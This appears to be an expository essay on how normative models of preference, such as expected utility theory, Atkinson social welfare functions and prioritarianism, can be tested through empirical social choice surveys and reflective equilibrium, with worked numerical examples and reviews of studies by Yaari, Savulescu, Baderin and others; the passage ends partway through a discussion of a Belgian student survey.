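# Testing normative models of preference with empirical social choice and reflective equilibrium

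## Normative preference models and the problem of testing them

A normative preference model is a formal account of what a person or a society ought to prefer, as opposed to what they do prefer. Economists, decision theorists and philosophers build such models to guide choices such as which of two risky treatments a patient should take, whether a tax that costs the rich more than it brings the poor is still worth having, and how a health service should divide its budget between more and less ill patients. The models conflict, and observation cannot directly show which is right, because they describe what ought to be the case. Their defenders therefore test them against moral judgements, mostly by two methods. Empirical social choice collects many people's judgements through questionnaires and experiments. In the method of reflective equilibrium, a thinker revises general principles and particular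 judgements in the light of each other until they agree. Researchers have applied both methods to prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is.

### Two models

Expected utility theory deals with one person's choices under risk. The person gives every possible outcome x a number u(x), its utility. The value of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability p of each outcome:

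EU = Σ p · u(x)

The person ought to choose the option with the highest value. Suppose one treatment adds ten years of life for certain, and another carries an even chance of 25 more years or immediate death. If utility is simply the number of years, the risky treatment has the higher value, 12.5 against 10. If utility is the square root of the years, so that later years add less, the safe treatment has the higher value, 3.16 against 2.5. The theory lets each person's utility function u differ, but it requires their choices to be consistent in a certain way. Theorists express this consistency in axioms, which are general conditions on preferences. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, list four. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers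 A to C. Independence means that whoever prefers A to B still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third option. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A social welfare function is the corresponding device for a society. It ranks distributions of income, health or well-being from better to worse. A common one goes back to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who published it in 1970. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of studies of people's distributive judgements, write it as a sum over everyone's income y:

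S = Σ y^(1−e) / (1−e), when e is not 1

S = Σ ln y, when e = 1

The inequality aversion parameter e sets how much more a unit of income counts when it goes to a poorer person. Giving one more unit to someone with income y raises S by y^(−e), so a unit given to someone with 10 counts 4^e times as much as a unit given to someone with 40. The two units count equally when e = 0, and the poorer person's counts four times as much when e = 1 and sixteen times as much when e = 2.

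Consider two distributions of income among three people. In A the incomes are 10, 20 and 60, and in B they are 16, 20 and 40. Compared with A, the richest person in B has 20 less and the poorest has only 6 more, so total income is 14 lower.

| Inequality aversion | A = (10, 20, 60) | B = (16, 20, 40) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | total 90 | total 76 | A |
| e = 1 | sum of logarithms 9.39 | sum of logarithms 9.46 | B |
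| very large e | lowest income 10 | lowest income 16 | B |

With e = 0 only the total matters. With e = 1 the score uses logarithms, so proportional changes matter. The richest person loses a third of their income in moving from A to B, so the poorest person's income must rise by half, to 15, for the two distributions to score equally. B gives the poorest person slightly more than 15, so it scores slightly higher. As e grows, the score depends more and more on the lowest income. At e = 10 the poorest person's term makes up 99.8 per cent of A's score.

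The order can also change more than once as e rises, as it does for A and a distribution C with incomes 9, 32 and 45. A has the larger total and the better-off poorest member, so it ranks higher at e = 0 and when e is very large, but at e = 1 C ranks higher, by 9.47 to 9.39. A person who ignores inequality and a person who looks only at the poorest member would both choose A, so an experimenter who asked only about this pair could not tell them apart.

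### The axioms

A good reason to test a social welfare function axiom by axiom is that most people can form a view about a single axiom, but few have one about a formula with an adjustable exponent.

Monotonicity is the axiom that raising one person's income while leaving all other incomes unchanged is an improvement. Its counterpart for well-being is the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. The two can give different results. Suppose the richest income in A rises from 60 to 100 and the poorest person suffers from the wider gap. The change is an improvement under monotonicity, but the Pareto principle does not apply because the poorest person's well-being has fallen.

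Under the transfer principle named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving income from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement if it does not reverse their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example in units of well-being. For four people, the distribution (10, 2, 25, 5) is worse than (7, 5, 25, 5), which differs only in that three units have moved from the first person to the second. Every Atkinson function with e above zero satisfies the income version of the principle. With e = 0, a transfer makes no difference.

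Separability means that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on the ranking. Suppose that well-being levels of (6, 6, 4, 4) are better than (11, 3, 4, 4). The third and fourth people fare the same in both outcomes, so if their levels were 90 and 20 instead, (6, 6, 90, 20) would still have to be better than (11, 3, 90, 20). This axiom is perhaps the easiest to doubt, because it rules out any concern with how the people affected stand relative to everybody else. Anonymity, which is less contentious, means that only the pattern of levels matters, so two people can swap places without making the outcome better or worse.

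A ranking is welfarist if it depends only on people's levels of well-being, not on how those levels came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism reports a theorem that a welfarist ranking must be prioritarian if it satisfies the transfer principle for well-being, separability and a continuity condition that excludes sudden jumps. This makes it worthwhile to test the axioms one by one, since anyone who rejects prioritarianism has to give up at least one of them.

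### Utilitarianism, prioritarianism and maximin

A utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, w₁ + … + wₙ. A prioritarian ranks them by g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), where g increases with well-being at a decreasing rate, so the same gain counts for more at a lower level of well-being. Maximin, which John Rawls made famous, ranks outcomes only by the well-being of the worst-off person. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties, comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on.

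Thomas Nagel described a case, to which Derek Parfit later added numbers, that shows how the three views differ. A parent of two children, one healthy and one ill, can move to the city, where the ill child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would do better. The well-being of the healthy and the ill child would be 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian chooses the suburb, by 34 to 30. A follower of maximin chooses the city, since 10 is more than 9. Prioritarians can choose either, because their view is a family of rankings, one for each g. If g is the logarithm, the suburb still wins. If g(w) = −1/w, which gives more priority to the worse off, the city narrowly wins, by −0.150 to −0.151.

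Questions about income make these differences hard to detect. If well-being grows with the logarithm of income, the utilitarian's sum of well-being is exactly the Atkinson function with e = 1. A utilitarian then also favours transfers from rich to poor, because money does the poor more good. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that studies of income redistribution cannot compare support for utilitarianism with support for prioritarianism. Asking about well-being instead would solve this problem, but a second would remain, because any prioritarian ranking is mathematically also a ranking by total well-being minus some measure of inequality. A person who thinks inequality is bad in itself and one who does not may therefore rank every outcome the same way, so their reasons cannot be inferred from their rankings.

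### Why a wrong prediction does not refute a norm

Beck and Jahn call a model descriptive when people use it to explain and predict behaviour, and normative when they use it for guidance. They hold that one model can serve both purposes without any change in its formal structure. The model's use affects how strongly a mismatch with people's behaviour counts against it.

The classic example is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in the early 1950s. The first is between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of 5 million in the second. No utility function fits both choices, because if the utility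 of nothing is zero, the first implies that 0.11 · u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 · u(5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller.

Expected utility theory fails to describe these people's choices, but it may still be the right standard for them. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's chief defenders, at first gave the paradoxical answers himself, but on reflection he changed one of his choices and kept the axiom. Allais thought the answers perfectly reasonable and the axiom at fault. Guala (2001), in *The logic of normative falsification*, reconstructs this quarrel and argues that the paradox's status as refuting evidence depended largely on a dispute about what rational decision is and how to justify a norm.

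Some applied researchers side with the model when it conflicts with people's answers. Beck and Jahn describe work from 2001 in which Bleichrodt and colleagues asked participants to rank medical treatments with certain and uncertain gains in life years. The researchers fitted a model of actual choice to the answers (cumulative prospect theory, a rival to expected utility that allows for common distortions in how people weigh risks). From that they derived an expected utility model of each participant, which they used to determine how the participant should have ranked the treatments. They treated any departure from that ranking as a mistake. Under this procedure, no answer from a participant could count against expected utility theory, so trust in the theory needs some other justification.

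One traditional way to defend an axiom of preference is by argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. This "money pump" supports transitivity, but it depends on assumptions a critic can reject, such as that preferences about stamps combine in a simple way with preferences about money. It also depends on the judgement that a person who ends up poorer for nothing has gone wrong. Even the most formal defence of an axiom seems to need some such judgement.

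### What "validate" could mean

If successful prediction is not the test, validating a normative model must mean something else. The most straightforward possibility is that the people concerned accept it. A social welfare function would then pass if those who would live under its policies agree with its axioms and rankings. Schokkaert and Tarroux argue on political grounds that a democracy can hardly put a theory of justice into practice without public support, and that even a theorist who thinks the majority is mistaken has to know what it thinks in order to persuade it. They also concede that majority support does not make a view of justice right. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that a theory is feasible, but at best indirect evidence that it is correct.

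Which of a person's preferences the test draws on also matters. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, distinguishes moral preferences, which must be impartial, from self-interested preferences, which he suggests determine how well a person's own life goes. On the account of well-being he describes, a social welfare function takes self-interested preferences as input. Whether the function itself is acceptable is a question for moral preferences, so someone who answers it by working out what she would gain has answered a different question.

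A second meaning is coherence with considered judgements, which are moral judgements made with adequate information, in calm circumstances and without a stake in the answer. One careful person's judgements may be enough, and the number of people who share them does not decide the matter. A thinker may also give up a firm opinion about a case if it conflicts with a principle she has strong reasons to keep, whereas an opinion poll has no step for such revision.

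The third meaning is success in guiding decisions, which is hard to assess because normative models contain deliberate falsehoods. Beck and Jahn's example is continuity, which attributes implausibly fine-grained preferences to people. Theorists adopt it for mathematical convenience, and nobody has shown that a person ought to have such preferences. This raises the question of how a model that misdescribes someone can give that person a reason to act.

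Beck and Jahn examine two answers. The first treats a model as an argument, with its assumptions as premises and its recommendations as conclusions. An argument needs true premises, however, and the continuity assumption is false. A defender can reply that it is close enough to the truth, but how close it must be depends on the model's purpose. This model is meant to give correct recommendations, so to judge whether the assumption is close enough, a user would already have to know which recommendations are correct, and would then hardly need the model.

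They prefer the second answer, on which a model extends justification from cases where people have firm and independently justified verdicts to cases where they have none. The model reproduces the firm verdicts from a few assumptions, which reveals a pattern in them. If the same assumptions imply a further verdict, its fit with the pattern is a reason to accept it. The false assumptions don't undermine this reason, since they are used only to capture the pattern. Suppose an official is sure of her judgement about a dozen tax reforms, and an Atkinson function with e = 1 reproduces nearly all of them. She then has some reason to follow the function on a thirteenth reform about which she has no opinion, which she would not have if it reproduced only three or four of her judgements.

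Beck and Jahn admit that the reason is fairly weak, and they leave open how many firm verdicts it takes. The account seems right within its limits. It implies that guidance cannot be a separate kind of validation when we test a model, because a model can only extend verdicts that are justified independently of it. Beck and Jahn name reflective equilibrium as a tool for supplying such verdicts.

### The origins of the two methods

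Nelson Goodman described the procedure behind reflective equilibrium in the 1950s, applying it to logic. He argued that people justify rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by showing that the two agree. When they conflict, people amend whichever they are more willing to change. Rawls applied the idea to moral philosophy and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started only from considered judgements, because he thought everyday moral opinion was liable to distortion. An equilibrium is narrow if a thinker compares only principles and judgements, and wide if she also weighs rival theories and background knowledge. Rawls endorsed the wide version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, reflective equilibrium is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. In its early form, it was a way for a single philosopher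 to work out her own views.

Economists had put distributive questions to other people before 1984. In 1977, for instance, Glejser and colleagues had students choose between allocations of scholarships. The programme of testing theories of justice in this way owes much to *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984), a study of how to split a bundle of goods between two people. Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared several rules, among them utilitarianism, maximin and various forms of bargaining, with judgements they collected by experiment. They presented the work as a contribution to reflective equilibrium and gave one section that title. In this method, the theorist draws up axioms, asks whether any rule satisfies them all, identifies every rule that does, and then looks for further properties of those rules that might be untenable. If there are any, the theorist revises the axioms and starts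 again.

Rawls's method already had this structure, but Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed the test of tenability. On their account, a rule fails if its prescriptions differ significantly from observed ethical judgements, and they went on to use their respondents' judgements for this test. They accepted that a theorist must at some point keep a theory despite judgements that still conflict with it, but they thought the study of distributive justice was still very far from that point.

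## Whose judgements count, and what they can establish

Before surveying the public about a normative model, a researcher has to decide how to use the answers, because that determines whom to ask. Suppose most people in a survey reject the transfer principle. A finance minister needs to know whether they are typical of voters. A theorist looking for a consideration she has overlooked cares about their reasons, even if only a few people object. If she wants to know whether the principle is right, she needs some reason to think their judgement adds to her own. Each of these uses has its defenders, but some philosophers think public opinion has no place in ethics.

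### What public opinion might be for

The case for ignoring public opinion is that majorities have often been badly wrong. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) recall that people once commonly believed, in some places almost universally, that women should be subordinate to men and that white people were superior. They quote the philosopher Peter Singer, who suspects that most intuitive moral judgements come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped a group to survive, and concludes that we had better forget such judgements. John Harris, another philosopher, dismissed as "useless" a very large survey about whom driverless cars should spare.

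Singer's argument counts against philosophers' intuitions as much as the public's. It is therefore an objection to reflective equilibrium as a whole, and gives philosophers no reason to trust their own judgements while ignoring everybody else's.

A milder position is that surveys show what people feel about justice, while ethics determines which arguments about justice are valid. Gaertner and Schokkaert (2012), in *Empirical Social Choice*, describe this view and argue that the two inquiries can help each other. They rely on the axiomatic method, which separates mathematical questions from ethical ones. Which axioms are compatible and which rules satisfy them are mathematical questions, so opinion has no bearing on them. Whether an axiom is fair is an ethical question that mathematics cannot settle, but surveys might help to answer it. The public can answer such questions because a single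 axiom is easier to judge than a whole theory, though it takes a further argument to show that their answers should count.

Political feasibility is the least disputed use, but it requires different data from a test of an ethical principle. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a 2015 experiment in which Kuziemko and colleagues gave some American respondents accurate information about the growth of inequality. They became more concerned about inequality but hardly more willing to support redistribution through the income tax, apparently because they distrusted the government. This distrust may be the main finding for a politician, but it is a distraction for someone testing a social welfare function, which does not assess whether a particular government is competent.

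Answers to survey questions about policy can also differ between groups that have the same ethical preferences. Schokkaert and Tarroux report a study by Kuhn in which East Germans seemed to want more redistribution than West Germans. Kuhn used the 1992 and 1999 waves of the International Social Survey Program, which asked both groups what they thought people in various occupations earned and what they ought to earn. The East Germans believed that wages were more unequal, but the two groups wanted the same degree of inequality. A survey that asked only whether the state should reduce income differences would have measured support for the policy correctly, but its results would have wrongly suggested that the groups had different ethical preferences.

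A third use is to discover considerations that theorists have missed. Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007), in *Allocating an indivisible good*, accept that surveys cannot replace careful thinking about justice, but hold that they can inspire theorists to improve a theory that omits an important social intuition. They distinguish "opinion discovery" questionnaires, which ask about fairness in terms close to everyday thought, from "axiom acceptance" questionnaires, which translate a formal axiom into a case and ask respondents to judge it. Opinion discovery suits this use because its questions don't confine respondents to the theorist's categories. In a well-known example, people judge income differences due to effort more leniently than those due to luck, a distinction that a welfarist function cannot represent. The number of respondents matters little here, since a single respondent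 can raise a good point that the theorist can then assess on its merits.

The most ambitious use of public judgements treats them as evidence of what is right. Schokkaert and Tarroux observe that a theorist's intuitions may be strongly biased if he is a white, male, highly educated professor with an income in the top tenth. They suggest adding other people's judgements to the facts that principles must agree with. The possible bias is a reason for the theorist to doubt his own intuitions, but the argument does not yet give him a reason to trust other people's judgements.

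The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that because people differ in their experience and commitments, a conviction they share has probably withstood more challenges than one person's peculiar opinion. This holds only if they reached it somewhat independently. Schokkaert and Tarroux note that the institutions people grow up with strongly influence their attitudes to distribution, and that differences between countries persist even after people emigrate. Agreement within one country may therefore reflect the influence of shared institutions, so agreement between people raised under different institutions is better evidence. University students add limited evidence for the same reason, since they share much of the professor's education even though they are younger and poorer than he is.

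Allard and Cova, in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, give a different reason for consulting the public. Some philosophers, such as Friedrich Hayek, have held that only human actions and their consequences can be unjust. Allard and Cova treat this as a claim about the ordinary concept of injustice, on which every competent speaker is an expert. In their survey, participants read about an illness that killed one in a hundred young adults. The cause was either genes, pollution from industry in general, or pollution from one firm. In the pollution cases, nobody knew about the pollution's effect. Half the participants learned that there was no treatment, and the other half learned that society had decided not to pay for one.

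When the cause was genetic and there was no treatment, 66 per cent still called the situation unfair. In the other five versions, between 93 and 100 per cent did. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary speakers apply "unfair" only to what people have caused. It is much weaker evidence about what society owes to the sick, and it is hard to apply to a social welfare function, which ranks distributions rather than describing how people use a word.

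### Miller's case for common opinion

The political philosopher David Miller gives public opinion a larger role than any of these. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he argued that a theory of justice should state more clearly and systematically the principles people already hold, and not look like something a philosopher has imposed on them. *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018), an exchange between Miller and four critics, describes existing beliefs as playing a fundamental, constitutive role in his method. This is a stronger claim than saying that such beliefs are evidence for principles whose correctness does not depend on them.

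Miller also requires a theory of justice to be publicly justifiable. Allard and Cova connect this requirement with the view that the purpose of political philosophy is to help people who disagree but have to live together reach some consensus. Even a true theory would be useless for that purpose if it rested on premises citizens could not accept. The requirement resembles political feasibility but is more demanding. A tax reform that fails to win votes this year may succeed later under a more trusted government, whereas a theory that cannot be justified to citizens fails, on Miller's view, as a theory of justice.

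The history of popular prejudice is a difficulty for this position. If popular principles help to constitute justice, it is not obvious how a theory could condemn one that nearly everyone holds. Miller could partly answer this objection, because a philosopher who makes popular principles systematic may find that they conflict, as they do in a society that believes in rewarding merit but bars women from the professions. A prejudice consistent with everything else people believed would be harder to condemn.

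A second difficulty is that people's principles may not match their verdicts about particular cases. Miller is mainly interested in the principles behind public attitudes, and treats reactions to particular cases as more superficial. In an experiment by Freiman and Nichols, participants rejected the general principle that people can deserve extra rewards because of lucky talents. But when participants read about individuals whose performance differed only because of natural talent, they tended to say that the more talented deserved more. Whether a theorist included reward for talent in her theory would therefore depend on whether she followed the principle or the verdicts.

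A researcher can test an axiom by asking respondents about the general principle or about particular cases. To test the transfer principle, she can ask whether moving income from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement, or she can ask which of the distributions (10, 20, 60) and (15, 20, 55) is better. If most respondents endorse the principle but prefer the first distribution, she has to decide which answer to trust before she can conclude whether the public accepts the principle.

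### Convergence between individuals

In a public reflective equilibrium, the judgements of people other than the theorist also carry weight. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop Rawls's method, kept it individual. Each person first brings her own judgements, principles and background theories into agreement, and then people compare results. Daniels rejected the proposal to start only from widely shared judgements, because this would mean seeking consensus too early and excluding possibilities that reflection might have vindicated.

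In his later work, Rawls gave the comparison a political purpose. A free society includes utilitarians, Kantians and followers of many religions, and they will not come to share one moral outlook. But each may find reasons in their own outlook to accept the same political principles. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a utilitarian might accept a redistributive tax because money does the poor more good, a prioritarian because gains to the worse off also matter more, and a religious believer because of a duty of charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls called a reflective equilibrium "full" when it is wide and everyone's considered judgements affirm the same conception of justice.

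Scholars disagree about how much Rawls wanted other people's judgements at an earlier stage. In *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the author and the reader counted. In a 1974 essay he described the moral theorist as an observer who sets out the structure of other people's moral conceptions, and Allard and Cova take this as support for empirical work. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, goes further and argues that justification was social for Rawls throughout. On this reading, justification begins from what the parties to a discussion have in common, and a single thinker could hardly survey all the relevant arguments.

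In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, the political theorist Alice Baderin (2017) doubts that anyone can keep the two stages separate. Defenders of the individual method admit that nobody fully reaches a stable equilibrium, so it is unclear when the comparison should begin. When two people compare their equilibria and disagree, they have to work out where they diverged and then reconsider their own judgements in light of each other's. Other people's views are by then part of the process of adjustment. This seems right, so the main question is how a theorist should use those views.

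Convergence also offers little guidance to someone designing a study, because a survey records what people think now, whereas an overlapping consensus concerns what they would accept after each had reflected at length.

### Survey data filtered by theory

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure, collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP), that begins with existing survey data and ends with a policy. Their example is the programming of automated vehicles, with data from the Moral Machine, an online study in which Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad's team identified nine preferences from some 40 million data points. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Weaker preferences favoured people of high social status, people of healthy weight, and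 women.

Researchers first screen the data. They discard answers that depend on wording, order or passing mood, and check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and are representative of the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, though over 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy.

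The Moral Machine's respondents were self-selected and disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues are partly reassured by the size of the sample and by the roughly 490,000 participants who described themselves in an optional survey. Among these participants, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to the answers and never reversed a preference. This comparison between groups is more reassuring than the sample size, since a larger sample doesn't correct for self-selection. But the comparison covers only the traits that the survey recorded.

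The second step is to compare the remaining preferences with moral theories that philosophers take seriously. Savulescu and colleagues use three. Utilitarians would save the lives likely to contain the most future well-being. Contractualists, in a simplified version of Rawls's view, would choose the rule people would want if they did not know who they would be in the crash. Kantians would refuse to trade one person's rights for the good of others.

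None of these theories supports sparing women over men, so that preference is rejected. Utilitarians and contractualists agree with the public that the number of lives saved matters, but strict egalitarians in the Kantian tradition might toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. In a separate study, only two of 109 participants chose to toss the coin. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for letting the preference for saving more lives shape policy. They leave age and disability for further inquiry, partly because the verdict on disability depends on how much a given disability reduces well-being.

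How strongly a preference is supported by its agreement with several theories depends on which theories are included and how independent they are. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people's choices behind a veil of ignorance often resemble utilitarian ones. If so, support from both utilitarianism and this form of contractualism is weaker evidence for a preference than support from two unrelated theories. Including several theories that forbid trading lives would also have changed the result. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject, as will usually happen in disputes about equality and total income.

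Policy researchers have taken up CREP. Bauer (2026), in a notice on *The Experimental Philosophy Blog*, describes a national programme in Singapore, partly led by Savulescu, that carries the method's name and studies longevity, precision medicine, pandemics and artificial intelligence. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare CREP with referendums and object that a referendum usually gives a coarse answer that misses the reasoning behind people's preferences. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to a large survey of forced choices unless respondents also give their reasons.

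### Interviews that revise the theory

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tried to learn those reasons directly. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals who worked with them. They started with a provisional theory, a list of the things a person needs to be able to do or be, then discussed it with the interviewees and revised it in response. They wanted both intuitions and theories from the interviewees, and called the method public reflective equilibrium.

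Baderin thinks this asks too much of the public. Interviewees had plenty to say about disadvantage, but they blurred distinctions the theory depended on, such as the one between what a person has and what she can do with it. People who do hold general principles may also give verdicts that contradict them, as in the experiment on talent. Wolff and de-Shalit do not explain how to combine two sets of principles and two sets of judgements when the sets conflict with each other and each is internally inconsistent.

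Their results partly support this criticism. The interviews led them to add one item to the list, the ability to communicate in the local language, but according to Baderin they more often reinterpreted answers to fit existing categories. The addition is still valuable, and a questionnaire built from the original list would probably have missed it. The method seems better suited to finding gaps in a theory than to deciding between theories.

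### Judgements on cases from the public, principles from the philosopher

Under Baderin's own, narrower proposal, the public supplies judgements about particular cases, and the philosopher supplies the principles and makes the adjustments. Her main argument is that a judgement can support a principle only if it was not already derived from that principle. A philosopher who has defended prioritarianism for ten years will probably see at once what it implies about a new distribution. If she then makes the judgement that prioritarianism requires, her judgement gives the theory little further support, even if she was not aware of applying it.

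Philosophers are open to this bias because they know how a case bears on the rival principles and may have staked their reputation on one of them. Baderin also cites evidence that they are more inclined than equally educated people to question their first reactions, which helps in most philosophical work but not in producing a judgement free of theory. She borrows a comparison with scientific experiments in which observations are classified by people who do not know what the experiment is meant to show. When Schokkaert and colleagues surveyed students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia, they similarly made sure that none had studied formal theories of justice.

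To test an Atkinson function in this way, a theorist would first ask people who had never heard of the function to judge pairs of distributions. She would start from the majority verdict on each pair, giving it less weight where opinion was more divided (how to combine conflicting opinions is a further problem). If reflection led her to a new principle that applied to pairs nobody had judged, she would ask the public to judge those pairs too.

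The argument is persuasive about philosophical principles, but people may bring other principles to questions about income. Baderin accepts that people have reasons in mind and claims only that these reasons are not systematic philosophical commitments. A long-time voter for a party that promises lower taxes may judge a distribution by the party's slogans, just as a prioritarian judges it by her theory. Researchers can look for signs of this by checking whether answers vary with party allegiance. Baderin and Miller both suggest a similar check for self-interest, based on whether answers vary with social class.

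### Uninformed respondents

A common objection to using surveys as evidence is that respondents have not thought about the questions, so their answers do not count as considered judgements. Respondents may confuse one question with another, for instance by saying whether a person deserves punishment when asked whether he was responsible. They may also reject the case as described. A respondent told that a transfer from rich to poor costs nothing may still assume that officials will waste part of it.

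Baderin replies that researchers can explain the case, test whether respondents have understood it, and exclude those who have not. In a study of moral dilemmas, Greene and colleagues asked participants to suspend disbelief, excluded those who said they could not, and corrected the remaining answers for what participants thought would really happen.

Baderin also denies that philosophers do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people, and that specialists in ethics were no less susceptible. Telling participants to reflect and making them wait before answering did not reduce the effect. Her explanation is that practice produces expertise only when it brings clear and repeated feedback, and philosophers get little feedback on whether their verdicts are correct.

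These findings show that philosophers have no clear advantage over the public, not that the public's judgements are reliable. For someone who already accepts that judgements about cases carry weight, that is enough reason to count the public's. Surveys have a practical advantage, because a researcher can vary the order of the cases between respondents and measure its effect, while a philosopher who has read them in one order cannot read them afresh in another.

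Wolff and de-Shalit reduce the problem differently, by choosing people who know the subject from experience. But some of these people stand to gain from the answer, and a considered judgement is supposed to come from someone with no stake in the outcome.

### Respondents who do not adjust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to Baderin's proposal that also applies to filtered surveys. In reflective equilibrium, a person revises her own principles and judgements to fit each other, but people who have answered a questionnaire revise neither. If a philosopher sets aside one of their judgements, they still believe it, so the agreement she reaches is between her principles and a selection of other people's opinions.

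Baderin accepts the division because she thinks such intricate reasoning can only take place in one person's mind. The objection applies less to Savulescu and colleagues, who are looking for a defensible policy and do not try to settle which theory is true. They would also let small groups of citizens deliberate before the experts do. Convergence is the only procedure that fully meets the objection, because it has everyone revise their own views.

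Baderin's answer seems sufficient for testing a model. A theorist can learn from strangers' judgements, just as an astronomer can learn from observations made by people who never hear of her theory. But the result can justify only the theorist's belief in the model. She is not entitled to tell respondents that their own judgements commit them to it unless she goes back and shows them what those judgements imply.

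### The theorist's last word

In three of the procedures, an expert makes the final decision. Savulescu and colleagues leave it to policymakers, who compare public preferences with a list of theories drawn from moral philosophy. Wolff and de-Shalit decided which remarks required a change to their list and which they could reinterpret. Baderin lets the philosopher override any public judgement, and the only consequence she mentions is that a philosopher who consistently does so shows a lack of seriousness about reflective equilibrium.

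That penalty is mild, because Baderin does not say how often is too often. Savulescu and colleagues can reply that the democratic process can still reject the policy they recommend. That process is a real check on policy, but it is a poor way to test an ethical theory, since voters may reject a sound theory out of self-interest.

Survey results alone do not determine what to revise, so someone has to decide. The objection is strongest when readers cannot tell which judgements the theorist discarded or why. She could answer much of it by stating in advance which judgements would make her give up an axiom, and by reporting afterwards every public judgement she set aside.

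### Matching the sample and the questions to the use

The table lists what each use requires. A study can serve more than one purpose, but a sample chosen for one may be unsuitable for another. For example, students who have not studied ethical theory are useful for testing an axiom, but their answers are little evidence of how a country would vote.

| Use of public opinion | Whom to ask | What to ask | What the answers can establish |
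|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nothing; the theorist relies on argument | Nothing about which model is right |
| Political feasibility | A representative sample of those who would vote on the policy or live under it | Support for specific policies, beliefs about present inequality, trust in government | Whether a policy could win support, and what stands in its way |
| Source of missed considerations | People with varied or direct experience of the problem, in any number | Open questions and interviews in everyday terms, with reasons | That a theory may have left something out |
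| Evidence of what is right | People without a stake in the answer or a theory to defend, from several countries and classes | Verdicts on particular cases, with checks on understanding, wording and order | Some support for or against an axiom, open to revision |

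## Turning a model into questions people can answer

Asking people whether they are prioritarians would tell a researcher very little. Most people have never heard the word, and a short definition would not help much. A utilitarian who was thinking of money rather than well-being would accept the definition too, and people who accepted it could mean anything from slight extra weight for the worse off to something close to maximin. Hardly anyone filling in a survey could work out what the theory implies about a tax or a health budget.

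Researchers can ask people about a theory's axioms one at a time, or they can work out what the theory and its rivals recommend in a particular case and ask which recommendation is best. Asking about axioms shows which axiom people reject, and because many theories share an axiom, one question can count against all of them. A recommendation follows from all of a theory's axioms together, so when people reject it, researchers can't tell which axiom is responsible. But people can compare recommendations, such as two ways of dividing a bag of fruit, without understanding the axioms behind them.

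### Testing axioms through a case

*Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist*, Schokkaert's 1998 survey of this research, includes a study that combines the two approaches. He and Devooght wanted to test the economist Marc Fleurbaey's account of equality of opportunity. On this account, society should compensate people for disadvantages they are not responsible for, but leave them with the results of what they are responsible for. One axiom requires that two people have the same after-tax income if they are alike in everything they are responsible for. Another requires that two people pay the same tax or receive the same transfer if they are alike in the traits that call for compensation.

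The respondents, 206 Belgian undergraduates, read about four workers. Barbara and Babette earn a basic income of 200, while Ann and Anna, who are less intelligent, earn 150. Barbara and Ann work hard, which earns each of them another 150. The government wants to redistribute, and nobody will work more or less as a result. If people are responsible for effort but not for intelligence, Barbara and Ann must end up with equal incomes, and so must Babette and Anna. Barbara and Babette must also pay the same tax. The only division that meets these conditions takes 25 from each of the two more intelligent women and gives 25 to each of the other two, leaving the hard workers with 325 each and the others with 175 each.

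The students chose from a table of possible divisions, and the researchers checked which of the two axioms each choice satisfied. Only 15 per cent chose the division that satisfies both, and 74 per cent chose one that satisfies neither.

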